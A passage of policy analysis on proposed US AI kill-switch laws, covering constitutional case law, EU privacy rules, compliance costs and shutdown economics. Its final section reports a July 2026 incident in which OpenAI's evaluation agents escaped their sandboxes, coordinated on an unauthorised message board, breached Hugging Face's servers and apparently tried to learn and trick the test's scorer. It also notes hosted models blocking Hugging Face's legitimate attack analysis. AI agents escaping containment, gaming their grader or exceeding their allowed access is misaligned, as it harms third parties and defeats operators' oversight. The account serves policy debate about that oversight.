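As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI kill-switch mandate, so any legal judgement of these proposals has to rest on cases about other technology. American appeals courts have ruled on compulsory monitoring of drones, trucks and fishing boats. All three cases involved the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures.

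The government usually needs a warrant to search where people reasonably expect privacy. The main exception here is for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners accept inspection as part of the business. The Supreme Court has recognised only four of these (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards) and has added none since 1987.

### Drones, trucks and charter boats

In *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), better known as RaceDayQuads v. FAA, a drone seller challenged the Remote ID rule, which requires most drones to broadcast a serial number and the positions of the drone and its controls during flight. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule because drones fly in the open, where their pilots cannot reasonably expect to keep their location private. The signal reaches only about a mile, and recreational pilots fly for an average of 94 minutes a month. The FAA had also dropped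 an earlier plan to have private companies log the flights for the agency to consult later.

In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), the Seventh Circuit considered devices that connect to a truck's engine and record driving hours. The court did not decide whether using the devices amounted to a search. It held that trucking is closely regulated, given its dangers, its many rules and the federal limits on drivers' hours since 1935. Inspection without a warrant still had to be reasonable, and the court found that it was because drivers often falsified paper logs, the devices collected little, and officials could use the records only to enforce the limits on hours. On June 12, 2017, the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2017).

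The government lost the third case, *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (Fifth Circuit, 2023). A fisheries rule required charter boats to send their GPS position to the government at least once an hour, even on private trips. The judges set the rule aside because the fisheries statute did not authorise it and the agency had not justified its costs or answered privacy objections. Boat owners earned about $26,000 a year, and the equipment cost $3,000 plus a monthly fee. The owners already reported their trips, and the government's lawyer could not name one false report. In the opinion's introduction, the judges call a Fourth Amendment violation very likely, but they later stress that they did not decide the question.

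| | Drones | Trucks | Charter boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Identity and position during outdoor flight | Engine use, time and rough location at set moments | Exact position, at least hourly |
| Who received it | Anyone nearby, with no central log | Driver and employer, who showed it to inspectors | The government |
| Closely regulated? | Not decided | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Rule upheld | Rule upheld | Rule set aside |

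### Applying the rulings to AI

An AI laboratory's logs most resemble a truck's because both are business records that inspectors want to see to protect outsiders. But inspectors had read drivers' paper logs for generations before electronic logging devices arrived, and AI has no such history of inspection. The Seventh Circuit treated danger as only one of three factors, and the Fifth Circuit urged great caution in adding to the list of closely regulated industries. A court following these decisions would probably find that AI development is not yet closely regulated.

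H.R. 9917 partly avoids this problem by relying on subpoenas, which a company can normally challenge in court before it faces a penalty. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show police their guest lists on demand, because the hotels had no such chance. The July 13 text is more vulnerable where it lets the Secretary of Homeland Security carry out checks after a shutdown, such as on-site inspections, because it mentions neither a warrant nor prior review. A court might save the provision by requiring a warrant unless waiting for one would be dangerous.

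Users have privacy rights in the logs too. The Supreme Court long held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give a business, such as the numbers they dial. It narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a phone company's records of a suspect's movements. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal at least as much, so users have a good argument that officials need a warrant to demand those conversations from the company. Demands for weekly totals or chip readings would raise far fewer objections.

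A company's server room is harder for the government to monitor than a drone because nobody can see into it from the street. Officials also couldn't rely on the owner working in a heavily regulated field. The Fifth Circuit insisted on defining the industry narrowly, and cited its earlier ruling that medicine as a whole is not closely regulated, though prescribing controlled drugs might be. A hospital's AI server is therefore not open to inspection just because the hospital practices medicine.

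A limited logging duty would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge. A server could record when a large job started, how many chips it used and when staff last tested the stop procedure, and the owner could keep that record for inspectors. A continuous feed of prompts would be closer to constant video surveillance, which the Seventh Circuit called "breathtakingly invasive" when it refused to read the trucking law as requiring it.

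Congress would also have to clearly authorise a telemetry feed. H.R. 9917 requires incident reports, but if the Secretary used that duty to justify continuous monitoring, companies would cite the boat case against it. Their argument has been stronger since 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The judges in both the truck and boat cases had applied *Chevron*.

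A home computer has the strongest protection. The drone rule exempts indoor flights, and the D.C. Circuit relied on that exemption when it rejected the seller's argument about privacy at home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house from outside. A laptop's AI logs would reveal far more than a thermal image, so compulsory telemetry from home computers would be very hard to defend.

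However, a law requiring AI software to include a stop button that sends no data and that only the owner can press would probably not involve a search. The D.C. Circuit distinguished between installing a device that could track someone and using it to do so. If officials could press the button remotely, doing so might count as a seizure, which the Supreme Court defines as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property.

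Home users might still have to wait before they could sue. The drone seller challenged the entire rule, so he had to show that it would be unlawful in every situation. A telemetry law covering both laboratories and laptops could survive a similar challenge because some of its applications would be lawful. The D.C. Circuit left drone owners free to challenge particular applications of the rule later, and laptop owners could presumably do the same with a telemetry law.

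### Shutdown before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away property without due process, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. Courts make an exception for emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago officials to seize poultry they considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately.

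Like H.R. 9917, the mining law gives officials five days to answer a request for relief. But a mine closure expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the site. H.R. 9917 puts no such limit on a shutdown order.

Courts usually weigh the private loss, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act. An order to stop an agent that was breaking into hospital networks would almost certainly survive that test for the first few days. After two months, the urgency would be weaker and the company's losses much larger. The risk of a mistake is also high because the order may depend on a judgement about a model's goals. The bill allows review by the appeals court, but that wouldn't fully solve this problem because appeals judges normally review an agency's written record and do not question witnesses.

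The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July has much better safeguards. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the commerce secretary made a new one. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company could request an expedited hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. Forty-five days is still a long time to close a business on a preliminary judgement, but these limits would make the law considerably easier to defend.

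Due process also requires fair notice of what a law punishes. A company fined under H.R. 9917 for not reporting a "loss-of-control scenario" could argue that it could not have known that an ordinary software fault counted.

Customers would have little constitutional protection. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew approval from their nursing home, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A court could easily treat a hospital that lost its AI supplier the same way.

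### Claims for taken property

The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A company under a shutdown order would keep its weights and machines but lose the income from them. Courts rarely treat a temporary loss of that kind as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

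The government would have an even better defence if the property was dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered owners to cut down cedar trees that spread disease to nearby apple orchards, and the Supreme Court did not require the state to pay for the trees. The company's claim would be stronger if the model proved harmless and the order stayed in force for years. Even then, a court would weigh the company's loss, its reasonable expectations and the purpose of the order, and the company might well lose.

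Disclosing trade secrets is riskier for the government than ordering a short shutdown. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that disclosing them could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality. The public-records exemption in H.R. 9917 lowers the risk, but a careless leak could still lead to a lawsuit.

### Are weights speech?

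Developers would challenge a ban on publishing weights under the First Amendment, arguing that it restricts speech. They would rely on disputes over a 1990s American rule that required a government licence to publish encryption software online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that source code was speech and that the licence was an unlawful prior restraint, which is a power to forbid publication in advance. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. The Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected expression, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

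Source code is speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas to one another. The same argument can be made for model weights, since researchers study them to learn how a model works and share altered versions with one another. If weights are speech, a law that makes a developer get permission before publishing them restricts speech in advance, and courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional.

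The best reply to the claim that model weights are speech is that people mainly use them to make a computer do something. Nobody writes weights by hand or reads them for their meaning, as programmers do with source code. Even if weights count as speech, the government may regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law behind the order targeted the program's function. Such a law must serve an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

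This reply is persuasive for a ban limited to models that tests have shown could help someone build a biological weapon. It would not justify a ban on publishing all large models, or on research papers about training them. No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech, so even a narrow ban would carry some legal risk.

The question could arise under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), even though the act contains no general ban on open weights. The act defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying and modification, so an emergency order against deployment could stop a developer from publishing weights. It also gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", and the developer would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it deployed the modified version. A duty to disclose facts is usually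 easier to defend than a requirement to get permission.

Users of a hosted model could argue that a shutdown cuts off their access to information, but recent law favours the government. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that threatened to close a video service with 170 million American users, because Congress was concerned about foreign access to their data rather than about what they watched. A shutdown to stop hacking could be defended on similar grounds, but not an order meant to silence a model's political answers.

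### Washington and the states

Congress can preempt, or override, state law. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier-safety laws as targets, though the word "new" could mean that laws already in force would survive. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, and their rules for organisations that use AI.

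Shutdown is not among the three areas, so California might be able to require a kill switch but not independent testing of it. That would remove one of the most useful parts of its recommendations.

Supporters of preemption want companies to follow a single set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, favours uniform standards over separate state ones, in remarks quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. An earlier draft from June would have overridden state rules for three years.

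Trahan's November 19 revision would instead set a federal floor. It would override state rules only where they protect people less than the federal law does. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu also opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling and is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that would also set a floor.

A federal floor with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would override California's current 15-day rule but leave its proposed 48-hour rule in place. The comparison would be harder if a state required a report within 48 hours but only after an injury, since the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers loss of control without injury. Trahan's bill text, when it appears, will have to specify whether courts should compare entire laws or individual provisions.

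H.R. 9917 has no general preemption clause and overrides only state public-records laws. If Homeland Security ordered a company to slow its model and California ordered it to shut the model down, the company could comply with both orders by shutting it down. A federal court might still block California's order if that order defeated the Homeland Security Secretary's choice of a milder measure.

A state order could also affect people far outside the state. The Constitution limits state laws that heavily burden trade between states, although in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that affected farmers across the country. A California order to cut off users in the state would be easier to defend in court than an order to stop the model everywhere. But the narrower order would do little to stop an AI agent from attacking California networks from a server in Texas.

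### The right to compute

Montana has limited its own power to impose such measures. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This is close to the strictest test American courts apply, and a state law requiring monitoring software on every private computer would probably fail.

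The act also requires organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk-management policy that considers recognised standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The enacted text does not require a kill switch, although some summaries mention a shutdown requirement that appeared in an earlier version of the bill. A power company in Montana could voluntarily include a kill switch in its policy.

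Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire, have proposed similar protections. None of these laws could block a federal kill-switch mandate, because valid federal law overrides state law. They would mainly stop states from adopting rules stricter than a federal minimum.

### European limits on telemetry from private machines

In Europe, privacy law restricts companies as well as governments. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company collects information about an identifiable person. Telemetry from a private machine would usually count as such information, since even a record without prompts may include a network address or a device number. The exemption for people who run a model at home for purely personal reasons does not cover the company that receives the telemetry.

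The company needs a legal basis for collecting the data. Consent works poorly for a safety mandate because people can refuse or withdraw it. A European or national law could require the company to collect the data, but the law would have to serve a public interest and be proportionate. The company would also have to collect no more than the purpose requires and delete the data when it no longer needs it. A count of chip-hours could meet those conditions much more easily than a transcript, particularly one containing medical information, which has extra protection.

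Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, anyone who stores information on a user's device, or reads information already there, generally needs the user's consent. The two exceptions cover what is needed to transmit a message and what is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that the rule applies even if the information is not personal, so removing names from telemetry would not avoid it.

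The same rule could apply to a remote kill switch, because a stop command sent to a laptop would probably store information on it. A developer would have a weak argument that the switch is a necessary part of the service when the user has downloaded a model to run offline and has asked for no service. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving part of the rule into the GDPR, with an exception for keeping a device secure. That exception could make a kill switch easier to justify but would not clearly cover general monitoring.

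EU privacy law lets national governments make exceptions for security and crime prevention if they are necessary and proportionate, but the Court of Justice has interpreted that power narrowly. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it rejected laws that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's communications to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed such retention for a limited time when a country faced a serious and genuine threat to national security. Neither case involved AI, but a permanent feed from every private machine would face the same objection, that most of the people it monitored had no connection to any threat.

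European law would also make it harder for American officials to obtain telemetry from Europe. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's demand for personal data is normally recognised only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. If Homeland Security ordered an American developer to hand over logs from a German hospital, the developer would need a separate legal ground under European law to send them. Without one, it could be fined in Europe for sending the logs or in the United States for withholding them.

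## What compliance and shutdowns would cost, and whom

Keeping the ability to stop a model costs a company money every year, even if the company never has to stop one. Shutdowns would be rare, but much of their cost would fall on customers and foreigners who have no duties under the law.

| Group | Cost of being ready | Cost of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Staff, drills, logs and reviewers | Lost sales, while many bills for computing continue |
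| Cloud companies | Agreeing and rehearsing a procedure with each developer | Lost resale income; little else at first if the developer must keep paying |
| Businesses that build on a model | A second model or a manual procedure, plus the full duties if they earn enough to be covered | Interrupted work and broken products |
| Small firms | No direct duty under H.R. 9917, but possibly higher prices | The same interruption, usually with fewer alternatives |
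| Publishers and users of open-weight models | Little, on the narrower reading of H.R. 9917 | None for copies on private hardware |
| Users abroad | Possibly higher prices | Loss of service after a decision by another country's government |

### The yearly cost of being ready

The July 13 text from the U.S. Congress contains no estimate of what H.R. 9917 would cost. Nikki Bhargava, the Reed Smith lawyer, told TechTarget that building the function into AI systems is "costly and burdensome" and that existing technology doesn't necessarily have it, but gave no figure.

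The table below estimates the cost of each part for a developer that processes a trillion tokens a day. It reuses the earlier figures for storing and reviewing logs, and the other inputs are illustrative round numbers. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes 336 working hours a week, or about ten employees after allowing for holidays and sick leave.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
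| Building and testing the controls | 30 engineers at $400,000 each | $12 million |
| Two people on duty at all hours | 10 employees at $400,000 each | $4 million |
| Storing six months of text | 0.7 petabytes | $0.2 million |
| Reviewing alerts | 520 reviewers at $100,000 each | $52 million |
| Reserve chips for an older model | 2,000 chips at $2 an hour | $35 million |
| Total | | About $103 million |

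Only the costs in the first two rows, $16 million together, follow directly from the duty to maintain a shutdown capability. A company could comply for less than a sixth of the total if it neither reviewed its logs nor kept spare chips, but its customers would then have nothing to switch to during a shutdown.

The European Commission's impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, which became the AI Act, estimated the cost of a different set of duties. It put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Organisations using such a system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Consultants produced these figures by breaking each requirement into tasks, estimating the hours and multiplying them by a wage. That method suits hiring software, where a few people do the work, but the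 figures can't be used to estimate the cost for a frontier model that runs in several data centres. They also cover all the high-risk requirements together, not just logging and the stop button.

Outside audits would add to the cost of compliance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a June 2026 proposal under which federally licensed organisations would audit frontier developers for safety incidents. Industry critics objected to the proposal's "aggressive auditing regime". One sign of the possible cost is METR's study of the Hugging Face breach, which used about $400,000 of API credits, not counting people's time.

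### What a developer loses in a shutdown

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing indicate how much revenue is at stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts annualized revenue at $81 billion, or $222 million a day. The company calculates this by scaling 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions up to a year, using internal data that no outsider has verified. Recorded revenue is lower because sales have grown so fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter, or $184 million a day.

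Both figures cover everything Anthropic sells, but an order might stop only one of the four tiers of Claude models (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) listed in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Assuming that tier brought in a quarter of sales, the company would lose up to $55.5 million a day, and less if customers moved to its other models. However, officials are most likely to stop a new model, and more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

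A shutdown would not reduce costs by the same amount. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, due in the 12 months after September 30, or about $194 million a day. EconoTimes reports that some of Anthropic's contracts require payment even for capacity it does not use. The company could use idle chips for training or for another model, but it would still owe the money.

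Those contracts protect cloud companies during a short shutdown. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google over the next seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah, so a lost week would hardly matter to either. A shutdown of several months could leave a major customer struggling to pay them and reduce the value of their investments, since both are among Anthropic's largest shareholders.

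The developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of the total loss from a shutdown. Customers lose little if they can buy the same work from a rival, but may lose far more than the model's price if they can't replace it. Still, the $20 million a day assumed earlier for a needless shutdown looks low for a leading model. At $55.5 million a day, a seven-day order would cost $389 million. An order that would prevent a $1 billion harm would then be justified only if the probability of danger were at least 28 percent, up from 12 percent.

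The prospect of an order can also do harm. After the June suspension, the analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions. That criticism is fair for an unexplained export order, but it applies less to an order under H.R. 9917, which would require a covered incident first.

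### The penalty arithmetic

The maximum fine for ordinary violations is $2 million a day, or $730 million over a year, which is more than the $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the bill. The maximum for violating the provisions on emergency orders is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year.

| Company's yearly revenue | Revenue per day | $2 million fine as a share | $20 million fine as a share |
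|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 146% | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 10% | 100% |
| $81 billion | $222 million | 0.9% | 9% |

The maximum fine could therefore ruin the smallest covered company within weeks, while the largest could pay it out of current sales. A fixed fine also shrinks relative to sales as a company grows. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion during October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. That increase reduced the $20 million fine from 10.3 to 9 percent of the company's daily sales.

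Comparing the fine with revenue makes it look milder than it is. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, Financial Express reports. A $20 million fine on each of the quarter's 92 days would have increased that loss to about $2.4 billion. But a company deciding whether to obey would compare the fine with what it could earn from the model in question. If the model brought in $55.5 million a day, the fine would take 36 percent of that revenue, so disobeying could still be profitable, especially if the company had to pay for the chips anyway.

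The Secretary of Homeland Security might be able to multiply the fine. The text sets a maximum for each day on which "such violation" occurs. The Secretary could argue that failing to stop the model, failing to preserve its weights and failing to notify users are three separate violations, with a combined maximum fine of $60 million a day, though a court might disagree.

Congress could avoid the problem by tying the maximum to revenue, as the EU does. A fine of $20 million a day would take about four months to reach $2.4 billion, which is three percent of Anthropic's $81 billion annual run rate. The June bill has the opposite weakness, because its penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in every six and a half minutes at that rate.

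A court order would probably be more effective than the fines at making a large company comply. If the Attorney General sued, a federal district court could grant "appropriate relief", which would presumably include an injunction. If the company ignored the injunction, a judge could hold it in contempt and impose rising fines or jail the executives responsible. The government could also seek an injunction urgently, without waiting for the hearing that must precede a fine. H.R. 9917 creates no criminal offence, but wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, which may help explain why Anthropic complied so quickly in June.

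A developer also depends on other companies that want to stay on good terms with the government. Its cloud partners could refuse to keep serving a model that Homeland Security had ordered shut down, and many business customers would leave.

### How customers can prepare

More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 30, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt such customers' work overnight. He worries that officials could harm the economy by using the kill switch too aggressively or without clear standards.

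Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to process 5,000 claims a day. If the model stops and each claim takes a person ten minutes, the insurer needs about 104 extra people working eight-hour days. At $40 an hour, they would cost about $233,000 over seven days. If keeping a second model tested and ready costs $50,000 a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of losing the first model for a week is above 21 percent. That is a high probability for government orders alone, but the second model would also help in an ordinary outage, and few insurers could find 104 trained people by the next morning.

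Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that organisations should first identify which important processes contain AI models, which providers they rely on, and what data and systems are connected to them. He and Barlet then recommend a fallback for the most important processes and, where possible, more than one provider. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also advises having a redundant system that can take over immediately.

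For some work, the best fallback is a manual procedure. A hospital can ask doctors to write discharge letters themselves, if they still know which details to include and have access to the right records. The hospital should try this for a day before a shutdown makes it necessary.

A second provider is less useful when everyone needs one at once. If the stopped model handled 40 percent of the market's requests, and the rivals handling the other 60 percent could each take on 10 percent more, they could absorb only 15 percent of the displaced requests. They would serve customers with reserved capacity first. If several models shared a fault, officials could also stop the fallback.

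Lawyers focus on contracts. Bhargava told TechTarget that a contract should allocate liability as well as include any kill-switch clause, because it is hard to prove whether the supplier's model, the customer's data or the customer's oversight caused the harm. Some states won't accept the defence that the AI acted by itself. She also advises customers to decide when, how and how far they would intervene in a system themselves, to reduce the risk without crippling a product they have paid for.

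A customer worried about a government shutdown order could ask for prompt notice, a refund for the period without service and a copy of any data it had supplied for further training. Suppliers will probably resist paying for a customer's lost business when the government ordered the shutdown. The customer would then have to insure against that loss or bear it.

### Whether the rules protect large companies

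Under H.R. 9917, a start-up has no duties until it earns $500 million a year from a model, and Bhargava expects few companies to reach that level. Below that threshold, a start-up has a small cost advantage over its largest rivals. The bill therefore largely avoids a problem that critics of regulation often raise, which is that only large companies can afford to comply, so new rules protect them from competitors.

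The critics have a better case once a company crosses the threshold. The $16 million staff cost in the example would be 3.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.02 percent for Anthropic. The maximum fines are also a much larger share of the smaller company's revenue. A phased threshold, with simpler duties and lower fines for the smallest covered companies, would reduce the difference.

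The Secretary could also lower the threshold by rule, and investors in a smaller company would have to consider that possibility. The objection is strongest against proposals with no threshold. The AI Emergency Button Act, as its sponsors have described it, may be one of these. A start-up with 20 employees would struggle to keep two on duty around the clock.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is more concerned about foreign competition. He told Reason that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. He compares AI with commercial drones, a market China came to dominate while American companies dealt with years of approvals and paperwork. The comparison is weak for a duty that costs a large developer well under 1 percent of its revenue and requires no approval before release. H.R. 9917 also covers foreign companies, so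 a Chinese firm that earned enough from a hosted model would meet the definition, though an order against it could be hard to enforce. Thierer's argument is more persuasive about shutdown orders, since customers may prefer a supplier that the U.S. government cannot shut down.

Companies exempt from the bill could still pay for it through higher prices. If Anthropic incurred the table's $103 million in costs and passed them all on, its prices would rise 0.13 percent, and a customer spending $100,000 a year would pay $127 more. If a company earning $500 million passed on just the $16 million, the same customer would pay $3,200 more. Competition would probably prevent that. Hürriyet Daily News, citing the research firm Morningstar, reports that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents.

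Small firms are more exposed to the shutdown itself. Guccione notes that large companies can afford to invest in a wide range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few. The revenue threshold exempts small firms from the duties but does not keep their work going when a supplier has to shut down a model.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A business that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware would lose nothing when a hosted model stopped. Others could rent eight chips, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model, for $2,688 a week or about $140,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour. Renting only when needed is much cheaper, but the chips may be unavailable when thousands of other customers want them too.

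Customers have been moving to open models anyway. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. The June suspension fell between those dates, but Hürriyet Daily News links the change to price. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform.

Restricting open-weight models would therefore also weaken customers' protection against a shutdown. According to TechRepublic, nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the government not to ban Chinese open-weight models, warning that a ban would raise costs and reduce competition. Chinese developers publish some of the strongest open models, so a ban would remove some of the best fallbacks.

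H.R. 9917 would cost most publishers of weights little unless officials read it as covering every downloaded copy. An older Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would be much harsher. It counts the release of an open-source system as deployment, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for deploying without complying. A non-profit laboratory that published a large enough model could owe at least $365 million after a year of non-compliance, even if the model earned nothing.

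### Users abroad

An American order to shut down a hosted model could cut off a hospital in Madrid as quickly as one in Chicago. Neither hospital could appeal under H.R. 9917, but the one in Chicago has a representative in Congress. The bill does not distinguish between users by nationality, which is an improvement on the June directive against foreigners.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. With reliable checks, a developer could obey an order to block foreigners without also blocking Americans. But everyone would have to prove their nationality to use the service, and foreign users would become easier to exclude.

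Linthicum expects some foreign customers to turn to homegrown models. He told Fortune that China has its own, but Europe has no real equivalent. European customers who wanted independence from Washington might therefore run an open-weight model, possibly a Chinese one, in a European data centre.

Losing those customers could cost American developers much more than complying with the bill. Assuming 40 percent of Anthropic's $81 billion in sales came from abroad, permanently losing 5 percent of those foreign sales would cost the company about $1.6 billion a year, roughly 16 times the yearly cost of being ready in the earlier table. To protect American sales abroad, Congress would therefore do better to make shutdown orders short and well explained than to weaken the duty to maintain a switch.

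## Whether the requirements would prevent harm

The duties are worth imposing only if they would make dangerous incidents rarer or less damaging. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a good test of the arguments over H.R. 9917 because both sides refer to it, and OpenAI and outside investigators have described it in detail.

### The supporters' case

In his office's announcement, Ted Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions such as financial transactions, and that powerful systems can go rogue or resist people who try to intervene. Moran says that keeping the ability to control what people build is a matter of stewardship. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says companies should never deploy an advanced model without a reliable off switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to act before a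 crisis forces it to.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, puts more weight on giving the government the power to shut down AI that threatens national security. He considers the bill a step towards dealing with larger dangers.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the kill switch to a car's brakes, which let people drive fast. He expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to release products sooner and win customers from those who can't. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build a switch, which somewhat weakens the case for requiring one.

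The supporters' best argument is that a switch is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. In the earlier example, a large developer spent $16 million a year on the staff needed to maintain a shutdown capability. That expense would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1.6 percentage points. The two sides dispute whether a switch would achieve even that. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but voters' support isn't evidence that a switch would work.

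### The opponents' case

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the system involved in the July breach "was directed to do something, and then did it", and found security flaws along the way. He doubts that the breach justifies a mandate. He also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because it might have threatened speech and created a single point of failure.

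Thierer's description of the breach does not fit the later evidence well. OpenAI had directed its agents to attack software inside a test, and some noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside that task. His point about speed is much stronger, because the attack had ended a week before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. Supporters can reply that a company with a working switch need not wait for the government's order, which is only a backup.

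Open-source developers have a different objection. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that no company working in secret can solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access to AI. His company had just needed such access itself. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

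This is a good argument against restricting open weights, but a weaker one against requiring a kill switch for hosted models. On its narrower reading, H.R. 9917 would not have affected Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The trouble came mainly from agents stuck on 198 tasks that, according to OpenAI's technical report, none of its models had ever solved.

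Agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet instead of giving up. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

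The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The table gives the main events, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
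| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service; an alert follows, but on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required |
| July 4–7 | Agents' activity crashes the service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
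| July 19 | A new alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
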